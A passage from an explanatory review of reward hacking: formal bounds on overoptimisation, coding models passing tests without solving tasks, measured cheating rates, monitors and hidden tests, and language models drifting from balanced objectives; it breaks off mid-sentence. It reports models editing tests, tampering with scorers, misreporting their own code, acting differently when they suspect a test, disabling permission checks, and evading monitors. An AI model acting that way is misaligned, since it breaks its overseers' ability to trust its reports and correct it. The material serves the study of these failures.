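The recommendation comes from a guarantee. Suppose the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r in the starting model's behaviour, and measure both gains in standard deviations of that behaviour. Then

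true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 0.9 and χ² is 1, the true gain is at least 0.38. If further training raises the proxy gain to 1.5 and χ² to 9, the lower bound on the true gain falls to −0.38, so the developer can no longer be sure of any improvement.

In the language-model experiment, the chi-squared penalty reached 16.94 and the KL penalty reached 16.81. The difference is smaller than the variation between training runs with the KL penalty. Both figures also come from the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a real developer could not observe the true reward.

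What the penalty compared mattered more for agents that take many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy could give slightly less insulin each time, which kept its individual actions close to the starting policy's but moved the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in actions did not improve on the starting policy. A chi-squared penalty on changes in the states and actions together reduced the shortfall in true reward by about a third.

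Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. This gives a tighter guarantee:

true gain ≥ r × (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

In the first example, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.38 to 0.46. In the second, the bound is still negative.

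The method had better worst-case results than the earlier one in tests that included traffic control, diabetes treatment and language models. This is partly expected, because the method optimises the worst case. Choosing r is the harder problem. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one that gave the best worst-case result. For the language model that value was 0.4, but this doesn't establish that the real correlation is that high. The correlation also places no limit on rewards for behaviour the starting policy never shows. The researchers left such cases out of their worst-case scores and reported their frequency separately.

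### Combining judges or choosing at random

Another remedy is to train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and distrust answers on which they disagree. Suppose three models give a strange answer scores of 9, 2 and 3, and an ordinary answer 4, 4 and 4. Choosing the answer with the highest average would select the strange one, but choosing the answer with the highest minimum would select the ordinary one. Neither rule helps if all three models overvalue length in the same way. In Liu's language-model test, an ensemble gave only a limited improvement over the starting model, and its worst-case result was worse than the robust method's.

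A *quantiliser*, which the AI-safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits the selection itself. It ranks the answers the starting model might give by their proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how likely the starting model was to give each one. If q is 1%, no answer becomes more than 100 times as likely as before. For any cost that is never negative, this means that

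expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the starting model

Suppose one answer in a million from the starting model does 1,000 points of harm, so the expected harm is 0.001 points per answer. With q at 1%, the expected harm is at most 0.1 points, even if every harmful answer has a very high proxy score. Calculating this limit doesn't require knowing which answers are harmful or how heavy the error's tail is. Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was under the starting model.

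The bound limits harm but doesn't guarantee a benefit. In the heavy-tailed example, picking from the top 56% of answers gives a good one 89% of the time, while picking from the top 1.2% does so only 66% of the time. The starting model must also be safe enough that its expected harm is still acceptable when multiplied by 1/q. The bound weakens quickly if a system quantilises each action separately, since ten actions with q at one half could make a harmful sequence up to 1,024 times as likely.

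### A limit on optimisation

All these methods require someone to choose a number, such as a penalty, a correlation or a fraction. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that for general-purpose AI systems nobody can know in advance where further optimisation starts to do harm. It concludes that developers need a limit on optimisation set on principle.

Maier and colleagues argue that a trained network never fully meets its objective, because it can represent only some functions, learns from a finite sample, and stops training before reaching the best possible version. The objective is also only a proxy for what the developers want. Because the developers cannot write what they want as a formula, nobody can measure the tail of the error. Maier and colleagues think it plausible that the harmful case is the default under continued optimisation. They add that a capable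 system acting on its own might learn to resist correction, because correction would interfere with getting a high score. By the time developers saw the failure, it could be too late to reverse.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from an unknown tail to a harmful default. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular distributions, and not knowing the tail is not evidence that it is heavy. Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails in the reward models they tested. But Gao's experiment showed a decline anyway, so light tails would not be enough to dismiss the concern.

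It is also hard to decide where to set a limit, because of the same ignorance that makes one necessary. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early with a safety margin, or restricting the size of the model. Early stopping fits Gao's results, but how far training can safely go differs between training methods. The case for smaller models is less clear, because in Gao's experiment larger reward models were safer to optimise against, and a larger language model didn't overoptimise more.

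Partial knowledge can help developers decide where to limit optimisation. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule needs only the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward, and Aouad's rule ties the KL budget to the number of comparisons. Such limits can rise as the evidence improves, which seems better than a fixed limit when mistakes are easy to correct. If a chatbot's answers become too long, its developers can collect new ratings and retrain it. Gao and colleagues calculate that replacing the reward model k times during optimisation would add βd log k to the final score, if α and β stayed the same each time.

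That approach works only if developers can recover from their mistakes. If a system could do irreversible harm or prevent its own correction, developers could not learn the safe limit by exceeding it, so the argument for stopping well short of it is much stronger.

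## Coding models rewarded for passing tests

A reward model can misjudge any answer, so developers use a program to check answers where they can. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), this program, called a verifier, compares a model's answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. An answer usually earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it doesn't, and training makes passing answers more frequent.

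The goal is software that works on every input its users might give it, but a test suite counts passed tests and can check only some of those inputs. When a person writes code that passes forty sensible tests, the code usually works on other inputs too, because the person was trying to solve the problem. A model trained on the test results gets the same reward for any code that passes, whether or not it solves the problem. The program that GenProg evolved to return an empty list was an early example, and current language models can pass tests in far more ways.

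### How shortcuts take over

Suppose a coding model makes two kinds of attempt at a hard problem. In an honest attempt, it writes code meant to solve the problem, which passes the tests 30% of the time. In a shortcut, it writes code meant only to pass the tests, which succeeds 90% of the time but never solves the problem. At first, one attempt in a hundred is a shortcut. After each round, the developer keeps the attempts that passed and retrains the model to produce the two kinds in the same proportions as among those attempts.

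Out of 1,000 first-round attempts, 297 honest ones and 9 shortcuts pass. The share of shortcuts therefore rises from 1% to 2.9%. Each round multiplies the odds of a shortcut by 0.9/0.3 = 3:

odds after t rounds = 3ᵗ × 1/99

The table assumes that every honest attempt that passes is working code.

| Rounds of training | Shortcuts | Attempts that pass | Attempts that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 30.6% | 29.7% |
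| 2 | 8.3% | 35% | 27.5% |
| 4 | 45% | 57% | 16.5% |
| 6 | 88% | 82.8% | 3.6% |
| 8 | 98.5% | 89.1% | 0.4% |

A developer who watched only the pass rate would see it almost triple while the model nearly stopped writing working code.

Real training also improves honest attempts, which this example leaves out. Each round, the odds of a shortcut would shrink slightly if honest attempts passed 95% of the time, but grow 18-fold if they passed only 5% of the time. The danger is therefore greatest on problems the model can't yet solve, and a model that has switched to shortcuts gets little practice at solving them.

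### When reward rises and correctness falls

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives exact conditions for this kind of failure. It divides answers into correct ones, rejected ones and *hacks*, which are wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. If p is the share of all answers that pass and q is the share of passing answers that are hacks, the share of all answers that are correct is p(1 − q).

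They treat training as a smooth climb in whichever direction raises p fastest. The pass rate then never falls, but q can go either way. At some point in training, reward rises while correctness falls if and only if, at some moment,

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as a larger share of passing answers are hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained as more answers pass. Suppose half of all answers pass and 20% of those are hacks, so 40% of all answers are correct. If the pass rate rises to 60% and the hacked share to 30%, the share of correct answers rises to 42%. If the hacked share rises to 40% instead, the share of correct answers falls from 40% to 36%.

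A second condition determines whether the hacked share grows:

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × |s_H − s_G|² > 0

Here s_G, s_H and s_N are the directions in which changing the model's parameters most increases the log-probability of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers, respectively. The first term is positive when a change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. Moya and colleagues call this leakage. Learning to read the tests closely might cause it, since this helps a model fix its code but helps it even more to tailor code to the tests. The second term, hack bias, is never negative and grows with q, because hacks that are already common contribute more to each update.

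If leakage is −0.3 and the squared distance in the second term is 1, the share of passing answers that are hacks shrinks when it is below 30% and grows when it is above. The directions change during training, so this tipping point moves. In a simple simulation, reward and correctness both improved when 10% of passing answers were hacks at the start. When the starting share was 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

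The researchers also tested a small language model on a task that required replacing a sequence of digits. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint that had those two right and the rest wrong. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had earlier trained the model on some examples that copied the hint, so the experiment shows how training can amplify a hack but doesn't measure how often a model discovers one.

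### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone is not enough to catch hacks, even if it includes every prompt, answer, verdict and parameter. Suppose that in one world every passing answer is correct, and in another some are wrong. If the verifier gives the same verdicts in both, training runs identically and leaves the same record. An alarm that uses only this record must therefore go off equally often in both worlds.

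For the same reason, no adjustment based on the record, including a penalty for moving away from the starting model, can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking correct answers. More verdicts from the same verifier don't help either.

In the proof, any passing answer may be right or wrong. In practice, someone who reads the code can often tell which, because they know what the program is supposed to do. That knowledge is the extra information about correctness that a developer needs under the theorem.

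Moya and colleagues use audits, which reveal whether particular passing answers are correct. Their method pushes the model away from audited hacks, which are incorrect answers that pass, but removes any part of the push that would slow the rise in the pass rate. The method therefore raises the probability of correct answers by as much as it lowers that of hacks. In the digit task, auditing every passing answer brought correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter brought it to 95.2%. The formal guarantee requires audits that cover all the hacks, so it doesn't apply to the second result, encouraging as that is. If the verifier also rejects some correct answers, the guarantee needs a further condition.

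### Frontier models in 2025

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes leading models that altered the scoring code or found the reference answer instead of doing the task. OpenAI's o3 did something of this kind in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies about 30% or more. On one RE-Bench task, METR eventually found such behaviour in every run.

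METR suggests this was partly because models could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench. The tasks may also have been harder, which fits the worked example. These figures are probably too low, because METR compared two ways of finding suspicious runs and each missed cases the other found. One flagged unusually high scores, and the other used a second model to read the transcripts.

Unlike the agent that played CoastRunners, which had no concept of a race, o3 could recognise that it was cheating. When METR asked it ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intentions, it answered no every time. On one task, telling it not to cheat made little difference. It planned an exploit in 80% of 20 attempts with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat and 95% when told to use only the methods the designer probably intended. With so few attempts, the increase to 95% could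 easily be chance. METR also points out that the model received no reward during these evaluations. Its behaviour is therefore evidence of what it had learned in training.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models cheat to pass tests. They changed the tests in existing coding problems to contradict the written instructions, for example by requiring a function to return 3 where the instructions imply 2. They told models to follow the instructions and to stop and report any faulty tests. A model could pass only by breaking the instructions, so its pass rate measured how often it cheated.

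GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks based on repairing real software when researchers changed one expected result, and on 54% when they added a test that contradicted an existing one. It cheated on only 2.9% of short programming problems with one changed result. Some models mostly edited the tests, though they had been told not to. Others left the tests alone and wrote code that recognised the tests or interfered with how they compared results.

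Stricter prompts reduced cheating much more on the short problems than on the software repairs. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strictest. On the software repairs, a similar change reduced it only from 66% to 54%. The loosest prompt also included a request to pass all the tests, so some of the cheating counted was an attempt to follow one of two conflicting requests.

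Letting models flag a task for a human and stop worked better on the repair tasks. It cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The tasks had no honest way to pass, so these rates measure a tendency to cheat under pressure and will be higher than the rate in everyday work.

### Rates in 2026

Models have become far more capable since then, but *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects mixed evidence on whether they cheat more. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of coding tasks. METR later found that, of the public models it had tested on its main software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated most often. But more capable models hacked less on another benchmark, SpecBench. The exploits have grown more elaborate. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were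 taking a test attacked the model repository Hugging Face and several other organisations, apparently to find the answers.

The laboratories publish some rates of their own in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated less than its predecessors on impossible coding problems. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside test of newer Anthropic models. The test used a *honeypot*, a task with a tempting shortcut, and then added a line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of its behaviour.

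| Model | Test | Cheating rate | Rate with an added line | What the line did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Impossible coding problems | 45% | 37.5% | Discouraged hacking |
| Mythos Preview | Impossible coding problems | 37.5% | 20% | Discouraged hacking |
| Fable 5.1 | Honeypot | 57% | 53% | Mentioned a benchmark |
| Fable 5.2 | Honeypot | 34% | 7% | Mentioned a benchmark |

The two tests are not comparable. The honeypot was also a task these models were known to cheat on. Across the set of tasks it came from, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%.

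The drop in the cheating rate from 34% to 7% is good news only if the model behaves equally well when it doesn't suspect a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites the system card for Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. In 43% of Anthropic's automated behavioural audits, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, the model's internal state suggested that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. cheema objects that the card gives little information about whether this awareness makes behaviour better or worse, or by how much. A low cheating rate on a recognisable test is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be.

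Monitoring real use avoids some of this problem but measures something different. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls, or launched helper agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Most completions give a model no reason to do either, so this figure can't be compared with a rate on impossible tasks, and it includes only what the monitors caught. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar warning that not observing failures does not prove that a model is reliable.

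### Misbehaviour outside the tests

A model that learns to cheat on tests might also learn to misbehave in other ways. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. According to Rogero's summary of the study, further training on human feedback removed this misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested the model only in conversation would have missed the remaining misbehaviour.

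*Inoculation prompting* was more successful. During training, the developer tells the model that exploiting the tests is acceptable, so when the model exploits them, training doesn't also reward it for disobeying. The developer removes this permission before release. Nobody fully understands why this works, and later research has found gaps in the method. Anthropic recommended it only as one of several defences.

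*Countdown-Code* (2026) tried the technique on two small open models that could cheat on arithmetic puzzles by tampering with the checker. The models exploited the loophole in nearly 100% of training attempts with the added instruction, but almost stopped without it. This shows that the behaviour had come to depend on the prompt, but the models had still learned it, so a user whose request resembled the training instruction might bring it back.

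Changing what the model has read seems to work less well. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but misbehaviour still spread when the model later learned to hack. The study also trained models in a version of the same coding environment with the loopholes closed, which helps separate the effect of hacking from that of coding practice.

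It is unclear how much of this carries over to ordinary training. *Shallow Beliefs* used 103 problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so correct solutions failed and training rewarded exploits almost exclusively. Most real test suites also reward honest work. Anthropic found that reward hacking spread to wider misbehaviour only under some conditions, in training where models could use tools. These studies show that reward hacking can lead to wider misbehaviour, but they don't measure how likely this is in a given training run.

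### Hacking without changing the weights

All these models learned through changes to their *weights*, the numbers inside the network, but a system can also exploit a checker when its weights stay fixed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three kinds of optimisation: training, selecting among a model's answers, and rewriting its standing instructions.

Keeping only attempts that pass the tests can make shortcuts common in the delivered code even when the model rarely produces them. The effect is easiest to see on a problem the model can't solve. Suppose honest attempts never pass, while 1% of attempts are shortcuts and 90% of those pass, so a single attempt passes 0.9% of the time. If the developer generates n attempts and keeps any that passes, the chance of ending up with a shortcut is 1 − 0.991ⁿ, which is about 60% for 100 attempts and 99% for 500.

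Revising a model's instructions can also introduce an exploit. Wahi describes a production system in which one language model found defects and explained them, and another judged the explanations. An automatic revision of the instructions raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge tended to pass, but the share of reported defects that were real did not change. Because the system reuses its instructions, such a revision affects every later answer.

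Wahi proposes a test for overoptimisation that applies to all three methods. From one step to the next,

proxy(t + 1) > proxy(t) and task performance(t + 1) < task performance(t)

where someone assesses task performance independently of the proxy. Every round in the earlier table of shortcuts meets this test. The revised instructions do not, because performance stayed the same. Wahi acknowledges that the test misses such cases, along with exploits that were present from the start. It also depends on the independent assessment, which may itself be a proxy with its own mistakes. A second set of problems marked by the same judge can show that a system has memorised the first set, but not that it has learned to flatter the judge.

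Instructions have one advantage over weights, which is that people can read and edit them. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, used a method in which one language model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions and keeps revisions that earn more reward. They tried it in three settings with flawed rewards:

- Multiple-choice questions, half of which came with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer and earned the reward.
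- Conversations in which agreeing with a delusion earned reward, but only if the user trusted AI.
- Word puzzles in which the model had to criticise its own solution, though honest criticism could lower its mark.

The optimised instructions usually described the exploit in plain language. When models hacked often, the instructions revealed the hack more reliably than the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. Biddulph and Carroll then had another language model delete the passages that described the exploit. The proxy reward fell, the true reward rose and hacking became less common, without any retraining.

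This makes the method useful for finding loopholes before training a model in the same environment. But none of the three settings involved coding, and all the exploits were simple enough to need no written reasoning. Complex coding exploits often appear in a model's reasoning, so instructions may have less of an advantage there. The researchers also told the editing model which hack to remove, and in most runs they explicitly asked for instructions that would exploit the reward. In two of the three settings, the best instructions earned less reward than reinforcement learning. In rare cases, the instructions led to hacking without describing it.

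### Hidden tests, stricter checkers and reviewers

Hiding the tests stops a model from tailoring its code to them. In ImpossibleBench, this reduced cheating to nearly zero but also lowered performance on ordinary tasks, presumably because models use visible tests to find their mistakes. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored performance on those tasks and stopped models from editing the tests, but not from tailoring code to them. The near-zero figure probably overstates how well hidden tests work. A model can't pass an absurd test without seeing it, but on an ordinary task bad code will pass if the hidden tests leave out the same cases as the visible ones. Rogero also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite. Developers who repeatedly choose models by their scores on hidden tests also gradually fit the models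 to those tests. Wahi addresses this by keeping a final set that nobody uses until the end.

A stricter checker closes loopholes that someone has already noticed, and it can help without being perfect. In the example of the two kinds of attempt, cutting the shortcuts' pass rate from 90% to 20% would reduce the odds of a shortcut by a third each round, as long as honest attempts still passed 30% of the time. But on a problem where honest attempts pass only 5% of the time, the same checker would let those odds quadruple each round. Strictness can lower the honest pass rate by rejecting correct but unusual solutions. Models also try other routes. When the team behind the Qwen models blocked some commands that gave access to answers, its agents tried different ones.

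Another language model can read each attempt and flag suspicious ones. Zhong and colleagues found that such monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on ImpossibleBench's short problems but only 42–65% on its software repairs. If shortcuts pass the tests 90% of the time and honest attempts pass 30% of the time, a developer could make shortcuts less rewarding by giving flagged attempts no reward. With a monitor that catches 86% of shortcuts, only 12.6% of them would be rewarded, well below the rate for honest attempts. With one that catches 65%, 31.5% would be rewarded, so shortcuts would still spread, though slowly. Even the better monitor may catch less cheating as training continues, because the shortcuts that still earn reward are the ones it misses. METR warns that training against a monitor can therefore produce subtler cheating, and recommends using its alerts to fix the scoring code instead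 of punishing the model.

Human reviewers can notice that code misses the point of a task even when no test covers the omission. But they are slow, and may need detailed knowledge of the task to tell a clever solution from a cheat. They can also wrongly believe a model's account of its own work. peralice at first thought some of an automatic grader's flags on Fable 5.2 were false alarms, because the model sounded honest. A closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code, which materially changed what the solution did.

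Reviewers can't read every answer, so they should choose which to read according to their aim. To correct training, they should sample answers that passed, because training reinforces only the hacks that pass. To learn a model's tendencies, they also need to read answers with lower scores, or they would miss many of the revealing attempts. METR's staff first found cheating on some tasks through high scores. When they read every run on those tasks, they found far more cheating, because many attempts had failed.

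## Language models told to keep quantities in balance

Under most of the objectives discussed so far, a higher number is always better, whether it counts microbes, clicks or passed tests. But for many things people want, more is better only up to a point. People need water, for example, but far too much is fatal. A designer can build such a limit into the reward that trains a system, or describe it to a language model in a prompt. Prompting is much easier, but so far it has worked unreliably.

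### Three alternatives to "more is better"

Suppose x is the amount of something useful. The designer could replace a score of x with one of the following:

- A *set point* is a target level, and utility falls on both sides of it. An example is −(x − 4)², which is highest when x is 4. Biologists call keeping a quantity near such a level *homeostasis*.
- *Diminishing returns* make each extra unit worth less than the last, as with log x.
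- A *cap* makes utility rise up to a limit and then stay flat, as with the smaller of x and 4.

The choice matters most when several uses compete for the same resources. Suppose an agent has 10 units to divide between A and B, and each unit produces 1.1 if it goes to A and 1 if it goes to B. If A gets x units, the plain sum of the outputs is

1.1x + (10 − x) = 10 + 0.1x

If A receives x of the 10 units, the sum 1.1x + (10 − x) rises until A has everything. The sum of the logarithms, log(1.1x) + log(10 − x), has slope 1/x − 1/(10 − x). The slope is zero at x = 5, so an agent maximising this sum divides the units equally.

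| Objective | Best output of A | Best output of B | Units left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of logarithms | 5.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Cap of 4 on each | At least 4 | At least 4 | Up to 2.36 |
| Set point of 4 for each | 4 | 4 | 2.36 |

An agent that maximises the plain sum gives B nothing even if A is only 10% more productive. With logarithms, the agent splits the units equally, which lowers total output only from 11 to 10.5. However, it ignores productivity and would split them equally even if A were a hundred times as productive. Logarithms also set no limit on growth, so with 1,000 units the agent would produce 550 from A and 500 from B. The capped agent has no reason to use the last 2.36 units but loses nothing by using them, while the agent with set points does better to leave them unused.

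An agent with a set point is still a maximiser. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) gives an agent a "drive" that depends on how far it is from its set point, and rewards it for reducing the drive. It proves that maximising the discounted total of these rewards is equivalent to minimising the discounted drive over time. Ordinary training methods can therefore handle set points. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and an agent at its set point increases its drive by 10, then returns one step later. It loses 10 units of reward and regains only 9 after discounting, so it does better to stay at its set point.

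### Feeding a simulated body

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models would keep to such objectives without any special training. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, and ran each task ten times for 100 steps. At every step the model saw the rules and the full history of its observations, actions and rewards. It then answered with one or two whole numbers. There were four tasks:

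- **One quantity to hold steady.** The model chooses how much to eat. Eating raises an internal level, and random changes lower it by 1 per step on average. Each unit of food earns 1 point, but if the level is more than 10 away from its target, the model loses 10 points for every unit of the difference.
- **Two quantities to hold steady.** The same rules apply to two independent levels.
- **Two totals to balance.** The model divides up to 10 units per step between totals that start at 110 and 120. The rewards follow the logarithm of each total, and the model loses points if the totals drift apart.
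- **A renewable resource.** The model harvests potatoes, which regrow faster when more of them remain, up to a limit of 20. It loses points for large swings in its harvest.

The researchers reported each kind of reward to the models separately, so a model could always see the losses from whatever it was neglecting. They give no overall failure rates because they aimed to describe the kinds of failure. The project's code repository, levitation-opensource's *BioBlue*, has a short verdict on each model from early 2025.

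| Task | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| One quantity | Generally succeeded | Generally succeeded |
| Two quantities | Failed | Failed, sometimes extremely |
| Two totals | Mostly succeeded with a hint, failed without | Failed |
| Renewable resource | Partly failed | Partly failed |

The hint was a sentence in the prompt that said balancing the totals was beneficial. Without the hint, the prompt said only that returns diminished.

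The failures on the renewable resource were mild. A steady harvest of 5 potatoes would keep the stock at its maximum of 20. In one run GPT-4o mini let the stock reach 20 but then harvested 2, 3 and 4 in rotation, an average of only 3. Claude harvested too much and slowed the regrowth, though it never used up the stock.

### From balance to one quantity

The failures with two quantities were stranger. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels near their targets for about 40 steps, then began adding too much to the second. By step 100, the second level was 227 above its target of 100.

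In the worst run that Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe, the model began increasing the amount it fed the second level by about 5 units each time. It gave 15 units at step 31, 20 at step 32 and 325 by step 99. The second level ended 10,978 above its target, while the first was 3 above. For the last of these large meals, the model earned 325 points for eating and lost more than 100,000 for excess.

Claude made a similar mistake with the two totals when it had no hint. The first total started 10 behind, so Claude was right to favour it at first, and by step 7 the totals were almost equal at 149 and 151. But Claude kept shifting units towards the first total until the second got nothing, and the totals finished at 1,076 and 154. By the last step, giving 10 units to the second total would have earned nearly seven times as much as giving them to the first. Before the penalty for imbalance, Claude's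 harvests earned about 254 points over the whole run, compared with about 337 for an even division.

In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report that some runs succeeded to the end, but that once a model started maximising one quantity, it usually didn't recover.

In BioBlue, the desired behaviour also earned the most reward, so the models lost reward when they departed from it. This differs from reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score by doing something its designers didn't want, as the CoastRunners agent did by circling the lagoon. The experiment is therefore not evidence that the proxy was wrong. It shows that a model can understand a balanced objective well enough to follow it for dozens of steps and still stop following it.

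### Why the models drifted

Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations without choosing between them. One is that the model may continue the pattern of its own earlier answers instead of following the instructions. A language model predicts likely continuations of text, and after dozens of steps its prompt contains a long record of those answers. The abstract of a later revision of *BioBlue* favours this explanation.

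The recorded actions look like continuations of a number series. From step 3, Claude gave the first total 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 9, 9 and then 10 units. In another run, GPT-4o mini gave the first total 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and then 0, even though the prompt included the hint. The format would have encouraged this, because the models answered only in numbers and had no room to write out their reasoning. However, the models also had a long history of numbers when they managed a single quantity, and they rarely failed at that. The later revision does not explain this difference.

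A second explanation is that models fall back on maximising when uncertain, perhaps because of their training. A third is that developers often combine training rewards as a plain weighted sum, which favours putting everything into one objective, as in the example with outputs of 11 and 0. This third explanation can't be complete, because even a model that only added up the rewards it saw would have stopped overeating long before the penalty reached 100,000 points, and would have divided its units evenly between the two totals. The explanation works only if the model added up the amounts of food or resources and ignored the rewards.

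The fourth explanation is that long, repetitive tasks gradually change a model's internal state, as boredom or tiredness might affect a person. Pihlakas and Kuriakose warn against taking that comparison too literally, and they did not examine the models' internal states.

The best way to test the repetition theory would be to remove the history, which the tasks don't require because the current state is enough to choose a good action. If the models then kept the quantities in balance, their earlier answers were probably the cause of the problem. Pihlakas (2025) proposed this test in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, along with regular reminders of the goal, notes in which the model summarises its reasoning, and trials of other models. He pointed out that a model might still make things worse when it saw only a badly unbalanced state, which would be evidence against repetition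 as the sole cause.

### Do larger models do better?

BioBlue's results cover only two models, both far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The closest comparison is a simulated fishery in which several copies of a model share a lake for 12 months. In the original study, *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), all seven of the Llama and Mistral models it tested exhausted the fish in the first month, so each copy caught only 20 tonnes out of a possible 120 over the year.

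*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found the same failure in GPT-4o mini. The larger GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept the fishery going for the full year. The failing models typically took more than 70% of the fish at the start, while the successful ones took less than half.

This suggests that some of BioBlue's failures may come from using small models. But the fishery has only one resource, and a year in it lasts only 12 steps, so it doesn't test for the drift that BioBlue found with two quantities. In the two studies, GPT-4o mini harvested too little when it managed potatoes alone and too much when it shared a lake, so its results on one task are a poor guide to how it would behave on another.

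### One metric as the sole objective

A more recent study, *Beyond the greenwash* (Northen and Wang, 2026), tested what happens when the instructions themselves push a model towards a single number. The researchers gave models operational decisions with at least two options, including one that was good for people, ecosystems and the AI system together, and another that did irreversible harm for a short-term gain. They used six levels of pressure with 40 scenarios each. The main results come from 22 scenarios per level that the researchers class as irreversible.

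They compared an open model, Qwen3-30B, with three versions retrained on documents about outcomes that benefit people, nature and AI together, including 198 adapted World Bank project evaluations. The table shows in how many of 22 scenarios each model chose the irreversible harm.

| Pressure | Original | Light retraining | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A performance target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
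| One metric as the sole objective | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A threat to decommission the model | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| An instruction to ignore side effects | 14 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Maximum | 17 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Naming one metric as the sole objective made surprisingly little difference. The original model still gave weight to the ecosystem in most cases, although the metric left it out. Its behaviour changed much more when the instructions told it to ignore side effects. A model that has learned ordinary human concerns can apparently account for some of what an objective omits, unless it is instructed not to.

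The sample is too small to say how reliable this is. If the 22 scenarios were a random sample, a result of 2 out of 22 would be consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 29%. The answers were also very short. When the researchers let the original model write more freely, it chose the harm in 6 of the 22 sole-metric scenarios, and in 4 even without pressure. But around half of the free answers ran out of space before giving a choice, so the researchers had to force one.

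The benefit of retraining is much clearer, at least on this test. Under maximum pressure, the number of harmful choices fell from 17 to 1 with the lightest retraining. All four versions went ahead every time in 16 other scenarios where that was right, such as controlling crop pests, so the improvement did not come from refusing everything. They also did equally well on a short test of general knowledge.

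Northen and Wang were surprised that heavier retraining worked less well, but this finding is less secure. They ran each test once, and they later found that a new version of the software that runs the models lowered the original model's overall score from 0.250 to 0.196, on a scale from 0 (never choosing the harm) to 1 (always choosing it). The overall scores of the three retrained versions differ by only 0.082, so a change in software could matter almost as much as the amount of retraining.

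The researchers also have a stake in the result, because they work at Bioaligned Labs, which released the retrained models and runs a public evaluation based on the same test. They keep the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but this prevents outsiders from checking whether the "harmful" option was always the wrong one.

Northen and Wang's public evaluation covers 21 deployed models. Overall scores ranged from 0 for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 to 0.927 for the worst model. They point out that Claude models helped write the scenarios, which might favour models from the same family. Each test involves a single decision, so even a perfect score of 0 is not evidence that a model would keep two quantities balanced for 100 steps.

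### Diminishing returns on lives

In these experiments, researchers gave the models an objective and watched what they did. Another approach is to ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and work out what objective would explain its answers. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, did this with numbers of human lives, animals and other goods. For each good, the researchers fitted a logarithmic curve:

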